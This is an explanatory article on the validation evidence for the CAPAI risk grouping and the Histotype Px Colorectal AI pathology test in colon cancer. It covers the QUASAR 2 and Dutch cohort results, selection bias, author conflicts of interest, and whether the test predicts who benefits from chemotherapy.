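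These inputs allow 30 combinations, twelve each for N0 and N1 and six for N2. Kleppe and colleagues estimated cancer-specific survival for such combinations in 997 patients from Norway and the UK, and used the results to define three risk groups. According to Matzko and colleagues, three-year survival is above 90% in the low-risk group, below 70% in the high-risk group, and in between for intermediate risk. A new patient's combination determines her risk group.

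CAPAI is therefore more like a lookup table than a second neural network. Arsela Prelaj, a Milan oncologist who commented on the Dutch study at a 2025 congress, said that combining the AI result with classic pathology makes it easier to interpret, according to The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification*. A doctor can use the table to see which finding moved a patient from one group to another, but still can't see why the AI gave the slide its label.

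The 997 patients were spread over 30 combinations, an average of only 33 in each. If 30 of 33 patients survive, the true survival rate could be from about 76% to 97%. Chance may therefore have put some of the rarer combinations in the wrong group, so the groups needed testing in other patients.

CAPAI also leaves out mismatch repair status. The classifier appears to overestimate the risk of tumours that have lost mismatch repair, and CAPAI cannot correct for this, so it could place a stage II patient with such a tumour in too high a risk group.

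### Two patients with the same stage

Suppose two patients, A and B, each have a T3 tumour and cancer in two of the 15 lymph nodes examined. Both have stage III, N1 disease, and the US guidelines class both as low-risk within stage III. The software labels A's slide "good" and B's "poor".

Suppose also that 94% of the development patients with A's combination survived their cancer for three years. (The survival figures in this example are invented.) That is above 90%, so A is low-risk. In the 2020 study, the adjusted hazard ratio for a poor label against a good one in stage III was 2.95. Applying that ratio gives B an expected survival of 0.94^2.95, or 83%, which makes B intermediate-risk. CAPAI follows the same reasoning but uses the survival observed for each combination, not a hazard ratio.

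Now suppose that both patients had T4 tumours and N2 disease, and that 80% of such patients with a good label survived. A would then be intermediate-risk. B's expected survival would be 0.80^2.95, or 52%, so B would be high-risk.

A poor label doesn't make a patient high-risk by itself. Among the 453 patients in the Dutch study, the software labelled 147 slides poor, but CAPAI placed only 82 patients in the high-risk group, so at least 65 patients with a poor label were in a lower group. Similarly, at least 36 of the 251 patients with a good label did not qualify as low-risk.

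### What the 2022 study found

Kleppe and colleagues tested the groups on 1,075 patients from QUASAR 2, all of whom received capecitabine after surgery. They also sorted them by a simpler rule meant to reflect current guidelines. Under that rule, patients are low-risk if they have a T3 tumour, no affected nodes and more than 12 nodes examined, and high-risk if they have stage III disease that is T4 or N2. Everyone else is intermediate-risk.

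The table gives the results reported in The ASCO Post's *New Risk Stratification System*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying each group's size by its three-year risk of dying of the cancer.

| Group | Patients | Three-year cancer-specific survival | Hazard ratio against low risk | Cancer deaths within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
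| CAPAI low | 445 (41%) | 97.2% (95.1–98.4) | 1 | 12 |
| CAPAI intermediate | 339 (32%) | 94.8% (91.7–96.7) | 3.06 (1.73–5.42) | 18 |
| CAPAI high | 291 (27%) | 77.6% (72.1–82.1) | 10.71 (6.39–17.93) | 65 |
| Guideline low | 142 (13%) | 96.4% (91.5–98.5) | 1 | 5 |
| Guideline intermediate | about 610 (57%) | 95.9% (93.9–97.2) | 1.13 (0.55–2.32) | 25 |
| Guideline high | about 320 (30%) | 79.6% (74.6–83.8) | 6.12 (3.09–12.10) | 65 |

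The pathologist's findings seem to contribute more to CAPAI's hazard ratio of 10.71 than the slide label does. The guideline rule, which uses no AI, had a hazard ratio of 6.12, and the label alone had one of 3.84.

Patients in CAPAI's intermediate group died of their cancer at three times the rate of the low-risk group, but survival at three years differed by only 2.4 percentage points, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.9. The hazard ratio covers the whole follow-up period, with a median of 4.6 years in the 2020 analysis of the trial, so the gap probably widened after the third year. This is plausible because a patient whose cancer returns in the second year may live for several more. The low-risk group's 97.2% survival at three years may also include patients who had a recurrence and died of it later, so it is not a cure rate.

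### How much better is it than the guidelines?

The two methods were about equally good at finding the patients in most danger. Each high-risk group included roughly 65 of the 95 or so people who died of their cancer within three years, and CAPAI's group was only slightly smaller. The slide label made more difference among the other 70% of patients. CAPAI split them into groups with a threefold difference in the rate of cancer death, whereas the rate differed little between the guideline rule's low and intermediate groups.

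Skrede and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2020, when they added the label to a detailed version of the stage and checked whether each patient's estimated five-year risk moved in the right direction. Among patients who did not die of the cancer, the share whose estimate fell was 58 percentage points larger than the share whose estimate rose. Among those who did die of it, the share whose estimate rose was only 3 points larger than the share whose estimate fell, which is well within the margin of error. This measure counts small and large changes equally, so it can make a marker look more useful than it is. Still, the finding fits the later result that the label is more useful for reassuring patients who will do well than for finding more of those who won't.

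The developers emphasise the size of the low-risk group, which was 41% of patients with CAPAI and 13% with the guideline rule. CAPAI classed as low-risk 325 patients whom the guideline had placed in a higher group, 284 in the intermediate group and 41 in the high-risk group. It must also have moved 22 of the guideline's 142 low-risk patients to a higher group. Kleppe and colleagues concluded that CAPAI finds substantially more patients whose prognosis is as good as that of the guideline's low-risk group.

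That is correct, but 13% is easy to exceed because QUASAR 2 excluded stage II patients without a high-risk feature, whom guidelines already spare chemotherapy. The guideline's low-risk share would be larger in a hospital's usual mix of patients. The 142 trial patients who counted as low-risk presumably had another high-risk feature, such as cancer in their blood vessels, that the simplified rule ignores.

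The guideline's intermediate group also did almost as well as its low-risk group. Merging the two would put about 70% of the patients in a low-risk group with three-year survival of about 96%, without using AI. Survival in CAPAI's low-risk group was only about one percentage point higher. The stronger argument for CAPAI is the hazard ratio of 3.06 between its two lower groups, which suggests that it distinguishes patients whose cancers kill them later.

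The 41 patients whom CAPAI moved from high to low risk deserve particular caution. All had stage III cancer with a T4 tumour or N2 disease, for which US guidelines recommend up to six months of chemotherapy. They make up less than a tenth of the low-risk group, so the survival of the whole group is weak evidence about theirs. Even if none of the 41 had died of the cancer within three years, their true risk could be as high as 7%.

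### Why many individual forecasts would be wrong

Despite its hazard ratio above 10, CAPAI can't reliably identify which patients will die of the cancer. If a doctor predicted a cancer death within three years for everyone in the high-risk group and nobody else, about 65 of the 291 predictions of death would be right and 226 would be wrong. The doctor would also miss about 30 deaths in the other two groups, for a total of about 256 errors among 1,075 patients, or 24%. Predicting that nobody would die of the cancer would produce only about 95 errors, or 9%, but would be useless for choosing treatment.

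The hazard ratio can be so large because the low-risk group had very few deaths, about 12 among 445 patients in three years. It also compares only the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups, leaving out the 339 patients in the middle, almost a third of the cohort.

A doctor can still use the groups to weigh treatment. A patient with a 22% risk of dying of cancer within three years may reasonably accept side effects that a patient with a 3% risk would refuse.

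### Which patients shaped the rule

The developers correctly defined the risk groups on one set of patients and tested them on another, but neither set was new to the project. The 997 development patients came from "two community-based cohorts" in Norway and the UK. That description fits the two Norwegian hospitals and the Gloucester study that supplied some of the slides for training and tuning the classifier, so the developers had very likely already used slides from many of the 997 to train or tune it.

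A classifier usually looks more accurate on patients it was trained on than on new ones. If that happened here, patients with a good label would have seemed at lower risk than they are, and patients with a poor label at higher risk, so the rule would give the label too much weight. This could make the rule less than ideal, but it would not inflate the results in QUASAR 2, whose patients were not used in training.

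The validation patients almost certainly came from the same collection of QUASAR 2 slides that the developers had used to validate the classifier, so the developers already knew that the label predicted survival in this trial. The 2022 study is a fair test of the borders they drew between groups, but it is not a second independent confirmation of the classifier.

Patients in the trial also did better than the cut-offs would suggest. Three-year survival was 94.8% in the intermediate group, where 70% to 90% was expected, and 77.6% in the high-risk group, where less than 70% was expected. The gap in the high-risk group could be partly because the label's effect was exaggerated in the development cohort, but differences between the patients probably matter more. The trial accepted only fit people who had, apart from the cancer, a life expectancy of at least five years. It also counted survival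 from randomisation, four to ten weeks after surgery, so nobody who died soon after the operation is included. And every patient had chemotherapy, which was much less common in the older hospital cohorts. The group names therefore don't correspond to fixed risks, and a doctor who wants to give a patient a percentage needs figures from people treated in a similar way.

The Research Council of Norway funded the 2022 study, but some of its authors also have a commercial interest in the result. Kleppe, Skrede and two of their 2022 co-authors reported owning shares in DoMore Diagnostics in disclosures published with the Dutch study in 2025.

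### What it means that everyone was treated

The validation is most useful for deciding whether low-risk patients need oxaliplatin, a question the company rarely raises in its publicity. Those in the trial had capecitabine without oxaliplatin, and 2.8% died of their cancer within three years. Adding oxaliplatin could have prevented at most those deaths in that time, and probably far fewer. This is useful to a patient worried about permanent nerve damage from the drug, although the trial's three-year figures don't cover later deaths.

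The data are much less informative about leaving out chemotherapy altogether. Kleppe and colleagues wrote that omitting it in the low-risk group "might be safe". *Personalizing treatment for colorectal cancer patients by combining tissue-based biomarkers and ctDNA*, from the developers' institution, Oslo University Hospital, makes a stronger claim, describing these patients as likely to survive equally well with and without chemotherapy.

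Because everyone in the cohort had chemotherapy, the results cannot show whether it helped the low-risk patients. Their three-year survival was 97.2%, and it would have been the same without capecitabine if the drug did nothing for them. But the results are also consistent with capecitabine halving their rate of cancer death, in which case survival without it would have been about 94.5%, with roughly 12 more deaths among the 445 patients.

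## Does the test work in other hospitals and in patients who had no chemotherapy?

Every patient in the QUASAR 2 validation had chemotherapy, and the developers' institute in Oslo prepared the slides. A stricter check would use new patients who had no chemotherapy and slides prepared by other laboratories. Bakker and colleagues did this in a nationwide Dutch study, which they presented in October 2025 at the congress of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO).

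### The Dutch patients and their results

Dutch oncologists use adjuvant chemotherapy sparingly, so the Netherlands has an unusually large number of untreated patients who would normally have been candidates for it. Researchers led from University Medical Center Utrecht searched the Netherlands Cancer Registry for people who had surgery between 2015 and 2019 for stage III colon cancer or stage II colon cancer with a T4 tumour. They kept only patients who were under 70 and fit, whose surgeons had removed the whole tumour, and who had no additional treatment before or after the operation. Patients counted as fit if they could manage close to normal daily activity or had no more than mild illness on the scale that anaesthetists use.

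The interim analysis covers 453 patients from 65 hospitals. The researchers retrieved the original diagnostic slides through Palga, the national pathology archive, scanned them centrally, and assigned each patient to a CAPAI risk group. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, next to the survival rates that defined the groups in 2022.

| CAPAI group | Patients | Three-year cancer-specific survival | Range that defined the group | Hazard ratio against low risk |
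|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 215 (47%) | 93.7% (90.5–97.1) | above 90% | 1 |
| Intermediate | 156 (34%) | 87.5% (82.3–93.1) | 70–90% | 2.1 (1.0–4.3) |
| High | 82 (18%) | 60.4% (50.4–72.5) | below 70% | 7.9 (4.1–15.2) |
| All patients | 453 | 85.9% (82.6–89.2) | | |

CAPAI clearly separated the patients at highest risk from the rest. The high-risk group made up 18% of the cohort but accounted for about half of the cancer deaths in the first three years, roughly 32 of 65. Its hazard ratio of 7.9 is lower than the 10.71 from QUASAR 2, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

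Survival in all three groups also fell within the ranges that defined them, whereas in QUASAR 2 the high-risk and intermediate groups fell outside theirs. A likely reason is that chemotherapy was less common in the cohorts used to set those ranges than in the trial. The Dutch percentages are also more useful than the trial's for deciding about chemotherapy, because that decision depends on knowing the risk without it.

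The difference between the low-risk and intermediate-risk groups is less certain, and it matters most to a doctor considering whether to leave out chemotherapy. The hazard ratio of 2.1 could be as low as 1.0, which would mean no difference, and the two survival intervals overlap. True three-year survival in the low-risk group could also be as low as 90.5%, which would mean that nearly one in ten patients died of their cancer within three years.

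ICT&health said the software predicts the risk of recurrence, but the Dutch study counted deaths among patients with a known recurrence. The 93.7% can therefore include patients whose cancer had returned but who were still alive, and the abstract gives no recurrence rate.

### How much of the result comes from the AI?

The abstract reports hazard ratios for CAPAI as a whole but does not compare it with T and N stage alone. Because CAPAI includes both stages, part of its hazard ratio of 7.9 would remain even if the slide label were useless, just as the guideline rule separated the QUASAR 2 patients without any AI.

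The make-up of the cohort gives a rough idea of what staging alone might have achieved. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* lists 88 patients with high-risk stage II disease, 272 with low-risk stage III and 93 with high-risk stage III. The last group is about the size of CAPAI's high-risk group. If those 93 patients died of their cancer at the same rate as CAPAI's high-risk group, as was nearly true of the corresponding groups in QUASAR 2, they would account for about 37 of the deaths. Three-year survival among the other 360 patients would then be about 92%, close to the 93.7% in CAPAI's much smaller low-risk group.

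The real figure for the 93 could be quite different, and the researchers presumably have it. A table of survival by stage, with and without the slide label, would settle this. Until they publish one, the Dutch study is good evidence that the combined method works in patients who had no chemotherapy, but weak evidence that the AI component is responsible.

Bakker and colleagues have announced a comparison with a balanced cohort of patients who did have chemotherapy. Bakker said at the congress that the comparison is meant to show how much chemotherapy helps, according to *ESMO25 CAPAI identificeert laag-risicogroep van LACC-patiënten met goede CSS zonder adjuvante chemotherapie*, a Dutch report for cancer specialists on oncologie.nu. The researchers do not appear to have published the result by early December 2026.

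### Why did these patients go without chemotherapy?

Arsela Prelaj, the oncologist ESMO invited to comment on the study, called it "fantastic" work but listed several weaknesses, including selection bias. Doctors may have withheld chemotherapy from patients who seemed to be at low risk. If so, the untreated patients had a better outlook than others with the same stage, and their survival would make going without chemotherapy seem safer than it is.

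The cohort does look lower-risk than average. Only about a quarter of its stage III patients (93 of 365) had high-risk disease, compared with nearly half in QUASAR 2. Bakker also estimated that of every ten stage III patients who have chemotherapy, five were already cured by surgery, two benefit from the treatment and three have a recurrence anyway. By that estimate, half of an untreated group should have a recurrence, yet only 14% of the Dutch patients died of their cancer within three years. Part of the gap exists because people can live for years after a recurrence, but a favourable mix of patients would widen it.

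Selection by stage causes limited bias, because CAPAI takes stage into account when it assigns the risk groups. Selection by warning signs that CAPAI doesn't use is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five low-risk patients have a 5% risk of dying of the cancer within three years, and the other one in five have cancer cells in the blood vessels and a 15% risk. The average risk is 7%. If patients with the warning sign are half as likely as the others to go without chemotherapy, the average risk in the untreated group is 6.1%. If they are a tenth as likely, it is 5.2%. Such selection could make survival look one or two percentage points better than it should, which matters when the expected benefit of chemotherapy is only a few points. It could hardly produce the 33-point gap between the low-risk and high-risk groups.

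Knowing why each patient went untreated would help to judge the bias. According to oncologie.nu, the researchers assumed that the patients had turned chemotherapy down themselves. Those refusals could still be related to the tumour, because patients usually decide after talking to an oncologist, and someone who hears that the outlook is good has less reason to accept treatment. Refusals for unrelated reasons, such as fear of nerve damage or being unable to take time off work, would be less of a concern.

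Another distortion arises in ordinary hospital records because many untreated patients are too frail for chemotherapy. Comparing them with treated patients makes the drugs look better than they are. Bakker and colleagues largely avoided this by leaving out frail and older patients, so their results don't apply directly to anyone over 70.

### Retrospective data and missing markers

Prelaj also objected that the study was retrospective, meaning that the researchers studied patients whose outcomes were already in the registry. This can be a serious weakness, because developers who know the outcomes can adjust a test to fit them. That risk is small here because the developers published CAPAI's rules in 2022, three years before the Dutch results, and the classifier dates from 2020.

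Missing patients are a more realistic concern. The abstract does not give how many people in the registry were eligible, how many had slides that the archive could not supply, or how many slides the software failed to classify. A final publication should include all three numbers.

A retrospective study also cannot show what happens when doctors act on the result. Some doctors may treat low-risk patients anyway, and some patients may not trust the result enough to refuse treatment. Prelaj cited ESMO's minimum requirements for AI biomarkers in oncology, under which a test that informs treatment decisions needs prospective validation. This means researchers enrol patients first, apply the test and then wait for the outcomes. Bakker agreed that CAPAI needs prospective validation before hospitals use it. Her group is preparing an intervention study that will combine CAPAI with other biomarkers,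 such as tumour DNA in the blood.

Prelaj also listed the lack of molecular markers as a weakness, naming tumour DNA in the blood, mutations in the cancer genes RAS and BRAF, and signs of immune cells in the tumour. Such a marker might predict outcomes so well that CAPAI would add little once a doctor knew it, and the Dutch interim results do not rule this out.

Mismatch repair is arguably a more urgent omission because doctors already use it to choose treatment. Franken (2026), a co-author of the Dutch CAPAI study, explains in the Utrecht doctoral thesis *Real-world data and biomarkers* that the recommendation to give chemotherapy in stage II applies to T4 tumours with intact mismatch repair. A patient whose T4 tumour had lost mismatch repair could therefore have gone without chemotherapy because of the guideline, and would probably have done well.

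It is unclear whether the cohort contains such patients. According to oncologie.nu, everyone in the cohort had a medical reason for chemotherapy, which should rule such patients out, but the selection criteria in the abstract do not mention mismatch repair. Only 88 of the 453 patients had stage II disease, so including such patients would have a modest effect on the overall results. The effect within stage II could be large, because if doctors followed the guideline, tumours without mismatch repair would be especially common among untreated patients.

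### Ohio State, Stavanger and other countries

Prelaj's remaining objection was that the evidence may not apply beyond Scandinavian and Dutch patients. That is a little harsh, since many of the slides used to develop the classifier came from British patients and QUASAR 2 took place in seven countries. But the Dutch study is a stronger test than the trial, because its slides came from routine diagnosis at 65 hospitals, where differences in cutting and staining could have caused the networks to make errors. The risk groups still differed in outcome.

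For patients outside Europe, the company's main partner is Ohio State University. Scientist Live reported that the university had agreed to run Histotype Px Colorectal on past patients with stage II and III disease and assess whether it could guide real decisions. The university's cancer centre, OSUCCC – James, outlined the study in *Multicancer detection tests, AI prediction tools among topics presented by Ohio State* (2024). Vidya Arole, a pathologist, and Eric Miller, a radiation oncologist, led the work, which combined the algorithm with clinical data to produce a risk score. They presented it at the 2024 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), and largely the same team later published a second abstract in a pathology journal.

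Neither announcement gives the number of patients, how many had chemotherapy or any survival figures. The announcements are evidence that an American hospital has tried the software, but not of how well it predicted survival. To assess that, readers would need a full paper on the Ohio study that gives the size of each group, its survival and the margin of error, as the Dutch paper does.

The validation at Stavanger University Hospital in Norway is at an earlier stage. CORDIS's *Precision biomarker based on digital pathology and artificial intelligence* lists it among the EU project's planned outputs, as a scientific article or abstract for submission, and gives no patient numbers, cancer stages or results. Even a good result would do little to answer Prelaj's point about countries. It could still help show how well the software works on slides from another hospital, especially if Stavanger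 also used its own scanner.

DoMore Diagnostics is more confident. In its progress report to the EU, also in CORDIS, it lists completed analyses and submitted publications from Europe, the United States and Japan, and reports strong performance in both treated and untreated patients. The company acknowledges there that full validation needs historical trials from more regions and with more types of treatment. In *Personalising cancer treatment with AI and digital pathology*, its chief executive, Torbjørn Furuseth, says that institutions in Japan, the United States, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, France, Mexico, Denmark and Norway are evaluating biomarkers of this kind. He cites studies only for the first three. Evaluations still in progress could turn out well or badly, so the other five countries don't yet count in the test's favour.

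### Who ran the studies, and who owns shares?

The developers in Oslo led the 2020 and 2022 studies. Outside institutions (University Medical Center Utrecht, Ohio State University and Stavanger University Hospital) lead the three later studies. This is an improvement, but the company is involved in all three.

According to CORDIS, the work is divided in the same way for the Utrecht and Stavanger papers. The hospital gathers the data and leads the publication, DoMore Diagnostics analyses the slides and assigns the classifications, and both sides plan the study and interpret the results. The Utrecht paper is also meant to assess the test as a predictive biomarker, and according to its description it will provide "supportive evidence for guideline inclusion, commercialization, and clinical use". This project plan specifies a favourable conclusion before the study is complete, which is a reason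 for caution, although ambitious wording is common in grant documents.

Seven of the 17 authors of the Dutch abstract have ties to the company. The table is based on their published declarations and affiliations.

| Author | Shares | Patent application | Position at DoMore Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepp De Raedt | Yes | Yes | Employee |
| Torbjørn Furuseth | Yes | None declared | Chief executive and co-founder |
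| Ole-Johan Skrede | Yes | Yes, two | None declared |
| Tarjei Hveem | Yes | Yes | None declared |
| Andreas Kleppe | Yes | Yes | None declared |
| Andreas Berg Storsve | None declared | None declared | Company affiliation |
| Lao Saal | None declared | None declared | Company affiliation |

Storsve, who coordinates the EU project, and Saal both gave DoMore Diagnostics as their affiliation, yet the abstract includes them among "all other authors", who declared no conflicts of interest. Any reader can see the affiliation, but the statement is misleading. The patent applications cover methods of analysing tissue images, and CORDIS lists the company as the applicant.

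None of the seven Utrecht authors declared a tie to DoMore Diagnostics. Bakker and Franken had research funding from Health~Holland, which sponsored the study as a public-private partnership. Jeanine Roodhart, the senior author, sits on the Dutch guideline committee for cancers of the lower digestive tract, which might one day decide whether to recommend the test.

Only De Raedt disclosed a link to the company in the Ohio State study, ASCO's *Clinical validation of Histotype Px Colorectal in patients in a U.S. colon cancer cohort*. He listed a leadership position, shares, a patent application and travel expenses. His co-author Giovanni Lujan, the pathologist who spoke for the university when it announced the agreement, reported advising Leica Biosystems, Philips Healthcare and Siemens Healthineers. Leica makes one of the two scanners the developers used in 2020.

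These interests probably had little influence on the labels themselves, because the software assigns them automatically and nobody can change a borderline result to suit the company without changing the program. The people involved have more freedom in choosing which patients to include, which outcome to emphasise and which comparisons to leave out. For example, there is no comparison with stage alone, and such a comparison could make the product look less valuable. An outside group could remove most of the doubt by running the software itself, on patients it had chosen, and publishing the result without the company's involvement. None of the Dutch, Ohio and Stavanger projects meets all three conditions.

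### Patients, scanners and tumours with little evidence

Histotype Px Colorectal is intended for a much broader group of patients than the groups in which researchers have validated it. According to Sectra's marketplace listing, the test is for any completely removed stage II or III colorectal adenocarcinoma, the most common type of bowel cancer.

Neither QUASAR 2 nor the Dutch study covers stage II cancers without high-risk features. Doctors already tend not to give these patients chemotherapy, so a low-risk result would rarely change their treatment. A high-risk result might lead to chemotherapy that the patient would not otherwise have had. The evidence that such a result is reliable in this group is weak, because it comes mainly from the cohorts the developers used to build the classifier and CAPAI.

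Evidence is also lacking for people over 70, for whom the decision is often hardest. The Dutch study excluded them, and QUASAR 2 accepted only fit patients. A tumour's appearance may be as informative at 80 as at 60, but a three-year risk estimated from younger, fitter patients could be wrong for someone of 80.

The Dutch and Ohio studies were also limited to colon cancer, although the product is for rectal cancer too. Many patients with rectal cancer have radiotherapy or chemotherapy before surgery, which can kill much of the tumour and scar what remains. A network that learned from untreated tissue could easily misclassify treated tissue. The Dutch study excluded anyone treated before surgery, so its results do not apply to these patients.

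There is also little evidence for some kinds of tumour. The Dutch abstract gives no separate results for tumours that lack mismatch repair, whose risk the classifier seems to overestimate, or for uncommon forms of adenocarcinoma, such as those that produce large amounts of mucus. The study had 453 patients in total, so these subgroups would probably be too small to give useful results. Testing the classifier in them will require larger cohorts.

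None of the patients in these two studies had oxaliplatin after surgery, although it is now standard in stage III. Doctors therefore cannot use either study to estimate the risk of a patient on FOLFOX or CAPOX.

Sectra's listing gives a figure of 4,500 patient samples for the test's training, testing and validation, which makes the evidence sound broader than it is. The figure matches the total of the four cohorts in the 2020 study (4,515), but that total counts most patients in the test cohort twice. There were at most about 3,660 different patients, and only the 1,122 from QUASAR 2 were entirely new to the classifier.

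The choice of scanner may be the most practical of these problems, since it changed many patients' labels in the 2020 study. The Dutch researchers avoided the issue by scanning slides from all 65 hospitals centrally, so their results support sending slides to one specialised laboratory. A hospital that wants to use its own scanner, particularly a different model, would first need to scan a set of slides on both its own machine and the central laboratory's, and count how many patients change risk group.

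## Does a risk estimate show who benefits from chemotherapy?

CAPAI sorts patients by their risk of dying of bowel cancer in both QUASAR 2 and the Dutch study. ICT&health also presented the test as a way to find patients who are likely to benefit from chemotherapy. Benefit here means the difference between survival with chemotherapy and survival without it. Nobody can observe both in the same person, so researchers have to compare treated and untreated groups. Neither study allows that comparison on its own, because QUASAR 2 has only treated patients and the Dutch cohort has only untreated ones.

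### Prognostic and predictive biomarkers

A prognostic biomarker, such as the number of affected lymph nodes, shows how a patient is likely to fare whatever the treatment. A predictive biomarker shows how much a particular treatment will change the outcome, as a PIK3CA mutation does for aspirin. Some markers do both, as loss of mismatch repair seems to do in stage II.

To check a predictive claim, researchers need survival rates for low-risk and high-risk patients, each group with and without chemotherapy. The table gives three-year survival for three invented markers.

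| Marker | Low risk, no chemotherapy | Low risk, chemotherapy | High risk, no chemotherapy | High risk, chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 92% | 60% | 66% |
| B | 90% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 60% | 77% |

All three markers predict survival without treatment equally well, so a doctor who saw only the two "no chemotherapy" columns could not tell them apart. But they have different implications for who should have chemotherapy. With marker A, chemotherapy helps both groups, and the high-risk group gains more. With marker B, only the low-risk patients benefit, perhaps because the high-risk tumours resist the drugs. With marker C, only the high-risk patients benefit.

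Statisticians call a difference in treatment effect between marker groups an interaction, and its size depends on whether they measure the effect on a relative or an absolute scale. With marker A, chemotherapy has a hazard ratio of 0.8 in both groups, meaning that it lowers the death rate by a fifth in each, so there is no interaction on the relative scale. There is an interaction on the absolute scale, because low-risk patients gain 2 percentage points and high-risk patients gain 6.

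If a marker is prognostic and the treatment works, the treatment effect can't be the same in both marker groups on both the relative and absolute scales. "Predictive" is therefore ambiguous. Researchers usually want to see an interaction on the relative scale before they call a marker predictive, since that would show that the marker reflects something about how the tumour responds to the drug. For a patient weighing nerve damage against survival, the absolute gain is what matters. The best argument for CAPAI relies on the absolute scale.

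### If chemotherapy helps everyone in proportion

Suppose that chemotherapy lowers the rate of cancer death by the same proportion in every risk group. The gain for each group then follows from its survival without treatment. Survival to three years is the product of the chances of getting through each short interval along the way. Multiplying the death rate by a hazard ratio h raises each of those chances to the power h, so the same holds for their product:

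survival with chemotherapy = (survival without chemotherapy)^h

In the Dutch low-risk group, three-year cancer-specific survival without chemotherapy was 93.7%. With h = 0.8, chemotherapy would raise it to 0.937^0.8, or 94.9%, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. In the high-risk group, survival would rise from 60.4% to 0.604^0.8, or 66.8%, a gain of 6.4 points. Dividing 100 by the gain gives the number of patients who must have chemotherapy for one more of them to survive to three years (the number needed to treat), which is 81 in the low-risk group and 16 in the high-risk group.

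The ratio of 0.8 is only an illustration, though it is close to the 0.81 for death in the pooled analysis of twelve stage II trials. NCCTG 874651, a randomised trial comparing chemotherapy with observation in high-risk stage II and stage III colon cancer, suggests a larger effect. According to an ESMO (2021) scorecard that rates the value of cancer treatments, five-year overall survival in the trial was 63% with observation and 74% with chemotherapy. The corresponding hazard ratio is ln(0.74)/ln(0.63), or about 0.65.

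Most stage III patients now also receive oxaliplatin. The six-year survival figures from MOSAIC, 72.9% with the drug and 68.7% without it, imply a hazard ratio of about 0.84 for adding it. If the two effects multiply, the ratio for modern chemotherapy compared with none is about 0.55. The table applies all three ratios to the survival figures from Bakker and colleagues, with the number needed to treat in brackets.

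| CAPAI group | Survival without chemotherapy | Gain if h = 0.80 | Gain if h = 0.65 | Gain if h = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.7% | 1.2 points (81) | 2.2 points (46) | 2.8 points (36) |
| Intermediate | 87.5% | 2.4 points (42) | 4.2 points (24) | 5.4 points (18) |
| High | 60.4% | 6.4 points (16) | 11.7 points (9) | 15.4 points (7) |

Whichever ratio is right, the high-risk group gains about five times as much as the low-risk group. The low-risk group made up 47% of the Dutch patients but would account for less than a quarter of the deaths that chemotherapy prevented. A hospital that treated only the other two groups would spare nearly half its patients chemotherapy and still prevent more than three-quarters of those deaths.

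The case for leaving out only oxaliplatin is even stronger. In the low-risk group, lowering the ratio from 0.65 to 0.55 adds about 0.6 percentage points to three-year survival, so about 160 patients would need the drug for one more to survive to three years. In the high-risk group it adds 3.7 points, or one more survivor for every 27 patients treated. Since oxaliplatin causes most of the lasting nerve damage, a low-risk patient could reasonably choose a fluoropyrimidine alone.

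These gains are rough estimates. The true survival of the Dutch low-risk group could be anywhere from 90.5% to 97.1%, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.6 points (with a ratio of 0.80) to 4.2 (with 0.55). The trials also counted deaths from every cause, including those chemotherapy can't prevent, such as heart attacks. If a quarter of the deaths in NCCTG 874651 had other causes, a ratio of 0.65 overall would mean about 0.53 for cancer deaths. The table also covers only three years, and some patients whose cancer has returned by then will die of it later. These last two points suggest that the lifetime benefit is larger than the table implies.

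The assumption that chemotherapy lowers the rate of cancer death by the same proportion in both risk groups is a bigger uncertainty. Suppose it halved the rate in low-risk patients but lowered it by only a tenth in high-risk patients. Low-risk survival would rise from 93.7% to 96.8%, and high-risk survival from 60.4% to 63.5%. Both groups would gain 3.1 percentage points, so a patient's risk group would not help in deciding whether to give chemotherapy.

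That possibility is biologically plausible. Franken found that recurrence despite chemotherapy was associated with gene activity patterns typical of cancer-associated fibroblasts, cells in the tumour's connective tissue that can support its growth. Franken also grew miniature tumours in the laboratory from patients' cancer cells, and those from patients whose cancer had returned after chemotherapy were more resistant to the drugs. Some tumours may therefore be dangerous partly because chemotherapy works poorly on them. DoMore-v1-CRC could have learned to recognise such tumours, since some of its training patients had chemotherapy.

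### Good performance in treated and untreated patients

In its progress report published on CORDIS, DoMore Diagnostics argues that the test has "potential predictive value" because it performed strongly in both treated and untreated patients.

Strong performance both with and without chemotherapy does not show that a marker can identify who benefits from it. With all three invented markers, high-risk patients do worse than low-risk patients whether or not they have chemotherapy. A study of marker B would find "strong performance" in both settings, although chemotherapy does nothing for the patients marker B labels high-risk. Any robust prognostic marker, such as the number of affected lymph nodes, should perform well in both settings.

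Similar performance in treated and untreated patients is, if anything, evidence that chemotherapy's relative effect does not depend on risk. If chemotherapy lowers the death rate by the same proportion in high-risk and low-risk patients, the hazard ratio between them is the same with or without treatment. If it lowers the rate by a larger proportion in high-risk patients, the hazard ratio is smaller with treatment. CAPAI's hazard ratio was 10.71 in the treated patients of QUASAR 2 and 7.9 in the untreated Dutch patients. The first is 1.36 times the second, which taken at face value would mean that chemotherapy is proportionally less effective in high-risk patients.

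The figure is far too uncertain to support that conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.1, and it comes from two very different groups of patients. The interval includes 1.8, the value in the example where both risk groups gained 3.1 points. The published results are therefore compatible with high-risk patients gaining either much more than low-risk patients or about the same.

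The Dutch results give the company good evidence of survival without chemotherapy. Its estimate of how much chemotherapy affects survival rests on an assumption taken from trials that did not use the test.

### Can the Dutch low-risk group be compared with QUASAR 2?

The difference in survival between the two cohorts may not reflect the benefit of capecitabine. Low-risk patients had a three-year cancer-specific survival of 97.2% with capecitabine in QUASAR 2 and 93.7% without chemotherapy in the Netherlands, a difference of 3.5 points.

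This is doubtful because the difference could be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 7.2 points. Something other than chemotherapy may also have affected the results. If the whole gap were due to capecitabine, the hazard ratio would be 0.44 in the low-risk group, 0.40 in the intermediate group and 0.50 in the high-risk group. These effects are much larger than those the randomised trials found for fluoropyrimidines alone, even allowing for the deaths from other causes in those trials.

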